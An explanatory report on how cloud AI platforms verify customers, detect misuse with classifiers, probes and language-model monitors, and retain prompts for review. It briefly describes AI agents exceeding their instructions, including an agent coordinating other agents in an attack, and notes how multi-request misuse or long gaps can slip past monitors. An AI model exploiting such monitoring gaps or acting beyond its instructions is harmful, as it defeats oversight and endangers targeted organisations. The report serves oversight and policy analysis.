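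They argue that the scheme is feasible because providers already have the data it needs. Bills and basic measurements of how the hardware is running are probably enough to tell training from other work and estimate its size, without anybody reading the customer's code. Learning more, such as what data went into a model, would require access that customers rarely give. They concede that customers could disguise their work or move it to a country with looser rules, so the scheme would need international support.

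The paper is mainly about companies that rent out hardware. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, but add in a footnote that the same four capacities could still help if governments wanted to regulate those too. Part of their argument is stronger for hosted models, because a platform that runs the model can technically inspect prompts and so learn far more about misuse than a company that only supplies chips. Their reassurance about privacy is weaker, however, because prompts are the confidential material they say their proposal would leave alone.

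### Two US proposals

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The rule grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, out of concern about foreign hackers renting American servers, and Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden added the AI provisions in October 2023. Heim and colleagues welcomed the plan as a start and wanted it to also cover American customers who use about as much computing power as the leading developers.

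The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training and left the future of the combined proposal uncertain, although the 2021 order still supported identity checks. Even in its original form, the rule probably would not have covered most users of hosted models. It would have applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, but a customer who sends prompts to GPT on Azure is using software that Microsoft chose.

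The Remote Access Security Act would use export controls instead. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing as an export. The bill would let the department regulate remote access, issue licences for it and penalise violations. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, controls would depend on a finding that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

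Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and the House passed its own by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. In February, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to prioritise the bill. On July 30, the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

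The bill would give the department a power and leave the details to later rules. Cloud companies could not obey those rules without knowing who their customers are and who owns them, so better identity checks would probably follow. It is less clear whether hosted models would count. Someone in Beijing who sends prompts to a model in Virginia is using restricted chips remotely in one sense, but never controls them. The definitions are already in dispute. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

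### What checks cost honest customers

Identity checks take staff and time. Anthropic already warns that reviews for Red Team Access are running past its two-week target because of demand, and applicants to that tier are a tiny fraction of all cloud customers. Heim and colleagues would reduce the expense by limiting their scheme to customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That limit suits the training of large models but would not help catch fraud. At the prices Microsoft listed for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, generating 200 text messages of 50 tokens each costs about 50 cents, plus a little for the prompts, so no spending threshold would pick out a customer who did this.

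A platform can instead base its checks on what the customer wants the model to do, as Anthropic does for security work. This concentrates the effort on people who ask for help with exploits. But the bank scammer needs only ordinary polite prose, which any customer with a payment card can get, and verifying everyone who wants that would be hard to justify.

Stricter checks are harder on small companies. A large company has a compliance department and probably a Microsoft account manager, while a two-person business cannot get Limited Access however honest it is. Even the Bedrock form, the lightest check, causes trouble. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked*, a post on AWS's support forum, a customer with a valid card reported that AWS refused the form and told them to open a support case. *AWS India account not authorized when submitting Anthropic FTU form* describes the same refusal in India, still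 unresolved after two days. Two complaints are little evidence of how often this happens, but they suggest that AWS screens some accounts in ways its instructions do not explain. Anthropic's approach to small testing firms is better because it lets them prove the same thing with alternative evidence.

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that users were concerned about how their data might be stored and used. Anthropic says that a specialist company, Persona, holds the verification images and that Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. It also says that neither company may use them for marketing, and promises not to train models on them. These limits are sensible, but a thief who broke into Persona would still find passport images. That risk seems easier to justify for someone who wants help writing exploits than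 for a student who wants help with an essay.

### A true name and a bad purpose

Determined criminals can meet some identity checks with a shell company, which has genuine registration papers and a valid registration number but no real business. Anthropic's requirement that small testing firms be at least a year old slows this down, but people sell unused companies that they registered years ago. Two certified testers and a convincing client reference are harder to buy. Each extra proof makes a false identity more expensive, which will deter casual fraudsters much sooner than an intelligence service.

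A criminal may not need a false identity. A professional penetration tester with a valid passport could find a flaw for a client and then sell it to an extortion group. An employee can misuse an approved account, and an honest company can come under new owners. In all these cases, the platform identified the customer correctly but could not tell from that how the customer would later behave.

Verifying customers' identities is still useful in two ways after someone misuses a model. The platform can recognise the same person or company if they apply again, so a banned customer needs more than a new email address to return. Investigators also have a first lead, which Heim and colleagues claim is the main benefit of record keeping. Both uses depend on somebody noticing the misuse, and the lead is of little use if the culprit lives where no court will pursue them.

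By default, Anthropic requires everyone in its programme for verified security customers to let it retain their prompts and answers so that it can look for misuse. This applies even to the customers it has checked most thoroughly.

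## Automated detection and its false alarms

Cloud customers send far more prompts than any platform's staff could read, so software scans them and picks out a small share for closer attention. It can miss a scammer's request or flag an honest customer's. Because honest customers far outnumber scammers, even a good classifier can flag more innocent requests than fraudulent ones.

### Scoring each request

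Of the three platforms, Microsoft describes its detection in the most detail. In the July 2025 copy of its abuse monitoring page, Microsoft calls the first stage "content classification". Classifiers check each prompt and answer for several types of harm and rate the severity of each type as safe, low, medium or high, the same levels the content filter uses. For violence, a question about the causes of a civil war might score low, a stabbing in a crime novel might score medium, and a death threat might score high. Some other classifiers give only a yes or no, for example on whether a prompt tries to jailbreak the model, meaning to trick it into breaking its rules.

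The content filter blocks or allows each request based on these scores, while abuse monitoring uses them as evidence about the account. So a request too mild for the filter to block can presumably still count against the customer.

Automated detection works only for harms that the classifiers can recognise, and Microsoft's content filter has no category for fraud. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring looks for the harms listed in its content rules, but it does not explain how it would rate the severity of polite messages from a scammer. According to the April 2026 copy of Microsoft's filtering overview, the filter also does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

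### Patterns across an account

Microsoft calls the second stage "abuse pattern capture". Software gives each account a score based on how often the customer's prompts and answers contain harmful content, how severe it is, whether the problem is growing and whether the customer seems to be doing it on purpose. Microsoft says that a large volume of severe content or repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, would be likely to produce a high score.

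The second example shows how software can estimate intent from a pattern of prompts, without any information about the person. One strange prompt may be an accident or a joke, but someone who tries forty ways to get past the same refusal in an hour clearly wants the answer. A novelist who writes one stabbing scene a week would produce a quite different pattern, even if each scene scored as high as one of those forty prompts.

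Repeated attacks can also come from honest users, such as a company testing its own chatbot before launch. Microsoft's rules allow some of this testing, but it produces much the same traffic patterns as misuse, so a person or another program has to read the prompts to tell the difference.

### Review by a language model

In Microsoft's third stage, the system may select a sample of the flagged prompts and answers for review, usually by a language model. The model checks whether the earlier stages were right, and Microsoft uses the result to help decide what to do about the customer. People may review the material if the model's confidence is too low in a complicated case, or if automated review is unavailable. Microsoft added the language-model review to its data-privacy page in November 2024.

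Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can apply a written policy to cases that weren't in the training examples. If it gets enough of the conversation, it can also recognize that a stabbing is part of a novel. It costs much more to run, which is a good reason to use it only on what cheaper software has already flagged.

Automated review can also run for customers Microsoft has exempted from human review. The model then checks prompts and answers as they pass through, without storing them. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when no person can check the result, but does not say how much less accurate, or how often its human reviewers overrule the model.

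### Google's classifiers and shingles

As of November 2026, Google Cloud may log prompts to most of Google's own models only after its classifiers detect something suspicious. For outside developers' models covered by its Advanced AI Safety Addendum, it logs everything and then runs the classifiers on the logs.

Google has a third process for what it calls Google Frontier Models. In November 2026 it listed only one, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), which, judging by its name, is presumably more willing than other models to help with security work. Google may log this model's prompts and answers, analyse usage patterns and create "anonymized shingles".

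A shingle is a short run of consecutive words. The sentence "please confirm your payment today" contains three shingles of three words: "please confirm your", "confirm your payment" and "your payment today". If the last word changes to "now", only the third shingle changes. Together, the two sentences have four different shingles and share two of them, so their similarity is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

The method is more useful on longer texts. Suppose a fraudster sends two 50-word messages that differ only in the name of the bank, a single word near the middle. Each message has 48 three-word shingles, and changing that word alters three of them. The two messages therefore share 45 of the 51 distinct shingles they contain between them, which makes them 88% similar. Software can find such near-copies among millions of messages without analyzing their meaning.

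The software can also do this without keeping the text. A common method is to turn each shingle into a number, called a hash, with a formula that is hard to reverse. Identical shingles produce the same hash, so the software can compare hashes instead of words. Google does not explain how it makes its shingles anonymous. If it uses hashes, they protect unusual text better than predictable text, because anyone who guesses a phrase can hash it and look for a match.

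Google also doesn't say what it compares the shingles with. It could look for the same request repeated within an account, or for the same text in several accounts that claim to be unrelated. Either would be useful evidence, but shingles measure the wording that texts share, not its purpose. Two honest shops that use the same template for delivery notices would match as closely as two scammers.

### AWS's classifiers and image checks

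AWS publishes less about its methods than Microsoft, which lists types of harm and levels of severity. In the November 2026 copy of its abuse detection page, AWS says that it may use automated detection on Bedrock, but it lists neither. It is more specific about what traffic it keeps for a second automated check, which runs after the customer has received the answer. It keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, but ordinarily keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

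If AWS keeps only the traffic that its first classifier flags, the later analysis cannot find misuse that the classifier missed. For example, if the classifier flags 90% of abusive requests and the later analysis recognises 90% of those, together they find 81%. If AWS keeps everything, the later analysis can find misuse that the classifier missed and compare requests that look harmless on their own, but AWS also stores many innocent prompts.

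AWS also checks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Bedrock or that models produce. If it flags an image, it may block the request and return an error. It may also store and review the image, but only to decide whether it is such material, and may report it to the authorities.

The two main ways to find these images automatically are to compare them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and to have a classifier judge what they show. Fingerprint matching rarely produces false alarms, but a newly generated image will not be on any list of known images, so detecting it requires a classifier. Classification is harder, and a family photograph of a child in the bath could cause a false alarm with terrible consequences for the parent. AWS does not say which method it uses, but fingerprints alone would be of little use for checking a model's outputs,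 because most of those images are new.

### How often a flag is right

Three measures describe how well a detector works:

- Recall is the share of abusive requests that the detector flags. The rest are its misses.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of honest requests that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are abusive.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, uses the first two measures but reports the miss rate (100% minus recall) instead of recall. Each rate describes the detector's performance on only one kind of request. Precision also depends on how common abuse is, and it matters most to the people who handle the flags.

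In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Abusive requests | Honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 |

The classifier flags about 10,090 requests, of which 90 are abusive, so its precision is about 0.9%. If a reviewer needed one minute for each flag, the platform would pay for about 168 hours of review to find those 90. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000 legitimate requests.

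People often overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another test of monitors, accounts for it by reporting precision as if 8% of requests were malicious, a figure from earlier research on language models in real use. At that rate, nearly 99% of the flags from the same classifier in the example would be right, solely because of the difference in how common abuse is. Microsoft, Google and AWS don't give a base rate in their descriptions of detection. Abuse probably makes up much less than 8% of business traffic such as summaries of customer complaints, so a platform that relied on that figure could badly overestimate its precision.

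### Counting flags by account

A platform can do much better by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose, again for illustration, that it has 100,000 honest accounts and 100 abusive ones, each sending 1,000 requests a day. Of an abusive account's daily requests, 20 are bad, and the classifier now catches only half of those. The false-alarm rate is still 0.1%. The platform investigates any account with at least five flags in a day.

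An honest account gets one false flag a day on average. If false alarms strike at random, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count. The chance of five or more is:

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)] ≈ 1 − 0.9964 = 0.0036

So about 0.4% of honest accounts, or roughly 364, cross the threshold. An abusive account averages ten flags from its 20 bad requests and has about a 99.4% chance of getting at least five, even without counting false alarms on its other requests. About 99 of the 100 abusive accounts cross the threshold, so about 21% of the accounts under investigation are abusive. If the platform had investigated the same day's flags one by one, only about 1% would have turned out to be for bad requests.

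However, honest accounts can cross the threshold by chance on any day, and over 30 days about 10% of them would do so at least once. That is more than 10,000 accounts, compared with 100 abusive ones. The platform could raise the threshold to ten flags, which an honest account would reach on about one day in nine million. But flags on bad requests would then bring only about 59% of abusive accounts to the threshold on a given day.

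### When false alarms cluster

False alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same honest customers, not at random as these calculations assume. A security firm, for example, asks about software flaws and stolen passwords every day. A helpline for victims of domestic violence might run a chatbot whose standing instructions mention assault. Because those instructions accompany every request, a classifier that wrongly flags them once may do so a thousand times a day.

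Suppose the average false-alarm rate is still 0.1%, but all the false alarms fall on 1,000 of the 100,000 honest accounts. The classifier wrongly flags 10% of the requests from those accounts and none from the other honest accounts. Each of the 1,000 accounts collects about 100 flags a day, so practically all 1,000 cross the threshold of five. Only about 9% of the accounts under investigation are abusive, compared with 21% before.

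Raising the threshold to ten flags reduces precision to below 6%, because all 1,000 honest accounts, which belong to security firms, still cross it, while only about 59 abusive accounts do.

A platform can learn from predictable false alarms. Once someone has confirmed that an account belongs to a real security firm, the system can compare its future traffic with what such a firm normally sends. Anthropic's customer checks for security work could confirm this in advance. But anyone who misused the firm's account would get the same allowance.

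### How well monitors do in tests

Research from Google DeepMind suggests that the security firm's problem is real. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, including having a second language model read each prompt. Used this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of harmless security questions that superficially resembled attacks. These included requests to explain a famous data breach and to check code for flaws. The model missed about 9% of short attack prompts.

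If just a tenth of a security firm's 1,000 daily requests looked like those questions, they would trigger about 14 false flags a day, almost certainly putting the firm over the threshold of five.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, flagged messages less readily than Flash. It flagged 7% of the harmless security questions, about half as many as Flash, but missed 16% of the short attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also tested probes. A probe is a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The probe they selected for further experiments missed as many short attacks as Flash and flagged half as many harmless security questions, but it raised more false alarms on ordinary coding requests. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash to run.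 The most accurate arrangement used the probe for clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The error bars were wide, so this combination's lead in accuracy over the other methods is less certain than the saving in cost.

Only whoever runs a model can use a probe, because nobody else has access to the model's internal activations. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude and Microsoft runs GPT. Google says its research led it to use probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, but those might not include the service it sells to cloud customers.

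When the researchers set the thresholds for their probes, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. This weighting makes sense for a company with mostly ordinary customers, but by design it leaves security firms with more of the false alarms.

False alarms can be much rarer when the subject is narrow. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for a 2025 version. Since nearly all of that traffic was presumably honest, 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. On 10 million requests, the new system would raise 5,000 flags instead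 of 38,000.

The new system also uses a probe to screen everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. Fraud would be harder to separate from honest traffic this way than requests for nerve agent instructions, which few honest customers need, because thousands of honest companies send payment reminders that can resemble fraudulent ones.

Misuse spread over many requests is harder to catch than misuse in a single request. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial conversations, some of which spread harm over several requests. When they allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones. In one comparison, a monitor that read only the current message caught 78%, and one that read the whole conversation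 caught 96%. This supports the platforms' case for looking beyond single requests. But a false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for a cloud platform, and the researchers warn that their results do not show how monitors would perform against a determined attacker.

Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors often flagged conversations in which the model had refused to help. When the model refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitors in this comparison flagged between 28% and 48% of cases. They count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. That standard seems too strict for a platform that wants to know what a customer is trying to do. A refused request for help with a phishing campaign is still evidence about the person who made it, and Microsoft treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent.

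| Monitor | Misuse caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár and colleagues) | 91% of short cyberattack prompts | 0.3% of ordinary coding requests; 14% of harmless security questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Kramár and colleagues) | 84% of short cyberattack prompts | 0.2% and 7% |
| Selected probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 91% of short cyberattack prompts | 0.7% and 7% |
| Anthropic's 2026 weapons classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | No comparable figure | At most about 0.05% of real traffic |
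| Most conversation monitors (Pramod and colleagues) | 78–96% of conversations with harm spread over several requests | Up to 10% of harmless conversations |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tests used different kinds of misuse and counted different things.

### What a second review can add

A language model that reviews flags could remove many of these false alarms. The closest evidence comes from network security, where software monitors a company's computers for intruders and raises alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) recommends a system that combines related alerts and then has Gemini 4 review them. In one test, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 a day to 3.3 without discarding any real attack that the earlier stage had found. Across several test environments, it removed 56% to 75% of false alarms, again without discarding a real attack. A smaller,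 cheaper model removed half of the false alarms in the first test but discarded one real attack.

The same kind of review did badly in other designs. In one group of them, the earlier stages found 53% of attacks, but Gemini's review of the alerts reduced that to between 30% and 41%. The better system gave Gemini fewer false alarms and more of the evidence about each attack. If the same holds for prompts, a reviewer should see much of an account's flagged history.

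A second review that removed three-quarters of the false alarms in the first example and kept every correct flag would leave about 2,500 honest requests flagged alongside the 90 abusive ones. The platform would still need to group the flags by account and have people check the serious cases.

The companies could report how precise their systems are. Microsoft's human reviewers confirm or correct the software's classification of the content they read, and in February 2026 Google described the same practice for the Gemini service it offers directly to developers. Counting the corrections would show how often the reviewed flags were wrong.

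Recall is much harder to measure, because someone would have to find the abuse the software missed. In the first example, ten abusive requests are hidden among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so staff would have to read about a million prompts to find one. Microsoft's limits on what its reviewers may open would also rule out such a search. A platform can send its own test attacks instead, but that measures recall only for the kinds of abuse its testers have thought of.

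## Keeping prompts for review, and which customers are exempt

A reviewer can check a flagged request only if someone has kept the prompt, but many business customers had arranged for zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, the platform stores neither the prompt nor the answer once it has responded, so software has to judge each request as it is processed. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR as a standard option for its strongest models. Customers objected, and the companies spent the rest of the year working out who should hold the data and who should read it.

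### What stored prompts add

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator could have good reasons to ask either question. Together, the questions may be preparation for a break-in, but a system can detect this only if it still has the first question when the second arrives.

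*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each agent's conversation presumably showed only part of the attack.

Under ZDR, Anthropic does not store a customer's prompts but keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can still count flags against an account. But the count stays at zero if every request looks harmless. Once the text is gone, nobody can recheck it with a better classifier or find out whether a flag was a mistake.

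The storage period limits what a system can find. If it keeps prompts for 30 days, it can compare today's request with one from three weeks ago. An intruder who waits five weeks between steps would escape that comparison, though few extortion groups are likely to wait that long.

### Why regulated customers object

A bank that stores its customers' data with a supplier has to account for every other company that handles the data. When Anthropic gained access to Bedrock prompts in June, it became what data-protection law calls a sub-processor, a supplier's supplier. InfoQ listed the consequences for regulated customers, including amended contracts, new records and a new legal justification for each use of the model. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that businesses also told it they must notify all their own customers when they add such a vendor.

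Some organisations cannot easily let outsiders read the material. Anthropic mentions privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which only people with the right training and clearance may see. US health-privacy law also requires hospitals to have a contract called a business associate agreement with a supplier before it may handle patient records. InfoQ quoted a Reddit commenter who had such a contract with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would now offer one through Bedrock.

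European customers worried about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. Securosis raised this concern about Anthropic. AWS is an American company too, so the risk already existed, but if a second company has access to the data, the authorities can demand it from that company as well.

### The terms side by side

The table gives the ordinary terms and the main exemptions. "Developer" here means a company other than the one that operates the service.

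| Models | Source and date | What the operator stores | Who may read it | Does the developer receive it? | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and other Azure Direct Models | Microsoft, May 2026 copy | Prompts and answers for human review; no period given | Authorized Microsoft employees, if flagged or part of a suspicious pattern | No | Customers approved for modified abuse monitoring |
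| Most of Google's own models | Google Cloud, November 2026 | Prompts, after a flag, for up to 90 days | Authorized Google employees | No outside developer | Customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google Frontier Models | Google Cloud, November 2026 | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Google employees, flagged prompts only | No outside developer | Master Agreement customers, from human review only |
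| Advanced AI on Google Cloud, such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | Google Cloud, November 2026 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Authorized Google employees, if flagged | Google requires sharing for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Projects with the developer's approval |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | AWS, November 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | No | No exemption needed |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, November 2026 | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS mentions only automated analysis | No | Eligible customers, on request |
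| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, November 2026 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | No | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Claude Fable in Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, November 2026 | All traffic, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, mainly if flagged | Anthropic operates the service | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |

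AWS and Google promise to keep Covered Model prompts for no more than 30 days, while Anthropic keeps them for at least 30. Anthropic then deletes them automatically unless it must keep them for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty. It can keep prompts and answers that its classifiers mark as violations for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relies on earlier press reports.

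Exemptions generally do not cover apparent images of child sexual abuse. On its own service, OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention (ZDR), and AWS says it may store and review such images on Bedrock.

### Azure's sampling and its exemption

On Azure, Microsoft stores prompts so that people can review them, since its automated review does not need a stored copy. The software first selects a sample of a suspicious customer's prompts and answers for them to review.

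Microsoft's reviewers can look up requests only by individual ID number, from specially secured computers, after a team manager has approved the access. Microsoft keeps each customer's prompts logically separate and within the geography where the customer set up the service. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. These limits address several of the objections that banks and hospitals raised about Anthropic. But a reviewer who sees only a sample may miss the request that explains the others. Microsoft's data-privacy page also gives no retention period, so a customer cannot tell how far back a reviewer could look.

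Customers that cannot accept human review may apply for "modified abuse monitoring" if they have a Microsoft account team. Microsoft then stops storing their prompts for review, and its staff cannot read them. Automated review may continue. If it detects possible severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, and may ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits.

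If a hospital with this exemption triggers a false alarm, nobody at Microsoft can read the prompts that would clear it. The hospital must then either give up some privacy or persuade Microsoft by other means.

An exempt customer can check that storage is off in the Azure portal. The overview page for its Foundry resource has a "JSON view", which shows the resource's settings as text. If storage is off, the list of capabilities includes `ContentLogging` with the value `false`; if storage is on, the entry is missing. A company that audits its accounts by searching for `ContentLogging: true` would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that Microsoft was storing nothing.

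### Google's three sets of terms

Google keeps flagged prompts to most of its own models for up to 90 days, up from the 30 days stated in 2025 versions of the page describing this policy. The longer period gives investigators more time to connect flagged prompts, but it does not help them find a campaign that never triggered a flag.

Google Cloud bases the exemption on the customer's contract. It may log prompts from customers under its online terms, which anyone can accept. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, usually large organisations, are exempt by default and do not have to apply or explain why their data is sensitive. This is a reasonable way to focus on unknown customers who sign up with a payment card, but it also exempts anyone who steals a large company's credentials.

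Google has partly closed this gap for its Frontier Models, which include Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It may log every customer's prompts and answers, but its staff may not read the logs of customers with a Master Agreement. The logs stay "inside the customer's environment" for up to 30 days, and Google says this arrangement meets ZDR standards for those customers.

"Zero data retention" used to mean that the prompt was deleted once the customer had the answer, but here it can now mean that a copy is kept for a month in the customer's own storage, where software may read it but the provider's staff may not. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar meanings in their own 2026 programmes. A company that promised its clients that nobody would store their data should check which meaning its lawyers intended.

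A customer using an outside developer's Advanced AI model needs that developer to approve an exemption for the project, even if the customer has a Master Agreement.

Google also does not let customers encrypt any of these three kinds of log with their own keys. This makes storing the logs in the customer's environment less protective, because a customer with its own key could block everyone else's access by withdrawing it.

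### A blocked request on Bedrock

AWS lets customers decide how much retention they will accept, and blocks models that require more. AWS defines four modes, from the strictest to the most permissive:

- `none`: AWS stores nothing.
- `default`: AWS follows the model's own policy, which may include storage for abuse detection.
- `aws_review`: AWS may store prompts and answers, and its staff may read them if the developer requires human review.
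- `provider_data_share`: the customer also permits AWS to share its data with the developer, although AWS no longer does so.

A customer can set a mode for its account and a different one for an individual project. A fifth value, `inherit`, means a project or account has no setting of its own. Bedrock checks the project first, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first setting that is not `inherit`. The model is available only if that setting is at least as permissive as the model requires.

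Suppose a hospital has set its account to `none` in AWS's Virginia region and left its project for discharge letters at `inherit`. A developer on that project tries to send a letter to Claude Fable 5.2.

1. The project is set to `inherit`, so Bedrock looks at the account.
2. The account is set to `none`, so that mode applies to the request.
3. Fable 5.2 requires at least `aws_review`.
4. `none` is stricter than `aws_review`, so Bedrock blocks the request.

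On the `bedrock-mantle` web address, which supports projects, the list of models shows Fable 5.2 as "unavailable" and gives the retention mode as the reason. On `bedrock-runtime`, which has no projects, only the account setting applies, and the developer would receive a `ValidationException` error.

The hospital can set that one project to `aws_review` and leave the rest of its account at `none`. AWS will then keep the project's Fable prompts but not its Opus 4.8 prompts, because Opus 4.8 does not require retention. The setting applies to one region at a time, so changing it in Virginia does not affect the hospital's work in Stockholm.

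This design favours privacy, because a customer who forgets to change the setting loses access to a model rather than accidentally consenting to human review. A company can also use a central policy to stop its staff from choosing a more permissive mode. But the design also gives developers who want the newest model a reason to press the security team for an exception.

### The summer of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on June 9, the day the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its launch post, AWS told Bedrock customers that they had to accept the rule and the sharing of their data with Anthropic. AWS also described the sharing in its documentation in June, but it now says there that no sharing takes place.

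A German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the new terms "a deal breaker". The way AWS introduced the change annoyed security teams as much as the rule did. According to Securosis, a single command could turn on sharing for a whole account, and anyone with a suitable key could send it. AWS had not yet published instructions for blocking this when it announced the models. The command was also recorded separately from the rest of Bedrock, in logs that many companies' monitoring tools would not cover.

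Microsoft had doubts too. On June 10, Reuters reported, citing The Verge, that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule. The Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was selling the same model to customers through Foundry and GitHub Copilot at the time. Limiting its own employees' use reflected poorly on the terms, but it was compatible with selling the model, since each customer can decide for itself how to handle its own secrets.

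Two days later, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models because of the US government directive described earlier. Sharing stayed on for customers who had enabled it during those three days until they changed the setting back themselves. Amazon later announced that Fable 5 was available again. A practitioner who tested it on July 5 for Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* still used `provider_data_share`.

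In August, Anthropic predicted in a risk report quoted by Axios that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. But it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests." On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system that it said would make such a rule unnecessary for its own customers.

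AWS had taken over the review by September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. AWS said in its post on the model that Amazon personnel would do the human review and that the model did not require sharing data with Anthropic. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* shows a real account that had been set to `provider_data_share` since June 9 and moved to `aws_review` on September 1.

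This addressed the concerns of customers who objected to Anthropic as an additional company with access, but not of those who objected to any outsider reading their prompts. AWS still kept the data for up to 30 days, and its employees could open it.

Google's position is still unclear. In late November, Google Cloud still required content sharing with Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whereas AWS said that Bedrock did not share content with any developer. Google's instruction does not name the later versions of either model, so Google may have written it in June and not revised it. But Google also says that developers' automated tools analyse the logs of Advanced AI models, so Anthropic may still have some access to those logs. Customers who care about this should get the answer in their contracts.

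### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Also on September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it said it had developed with more than 100 customers and the three cloud platforms. Under EFS, prompts are still stored, but the customer holds them and decides who reads them.

The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They also check for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the case and can look up the relevant conversations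 in its own storage.

According to Pogorelec, no employee of Anthropic or the cloud platform can read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the platform runs the monitoring software and the data stays in its environment. Customers pay for the storage, but Anthropic does not charge for EFS. They can adopt customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately.

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a beta on November 23, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). It is available on Bedrock, Google Cloud, Claude Platform and Claude Platform on AWS, and Microsoft Foundry is due to follow.

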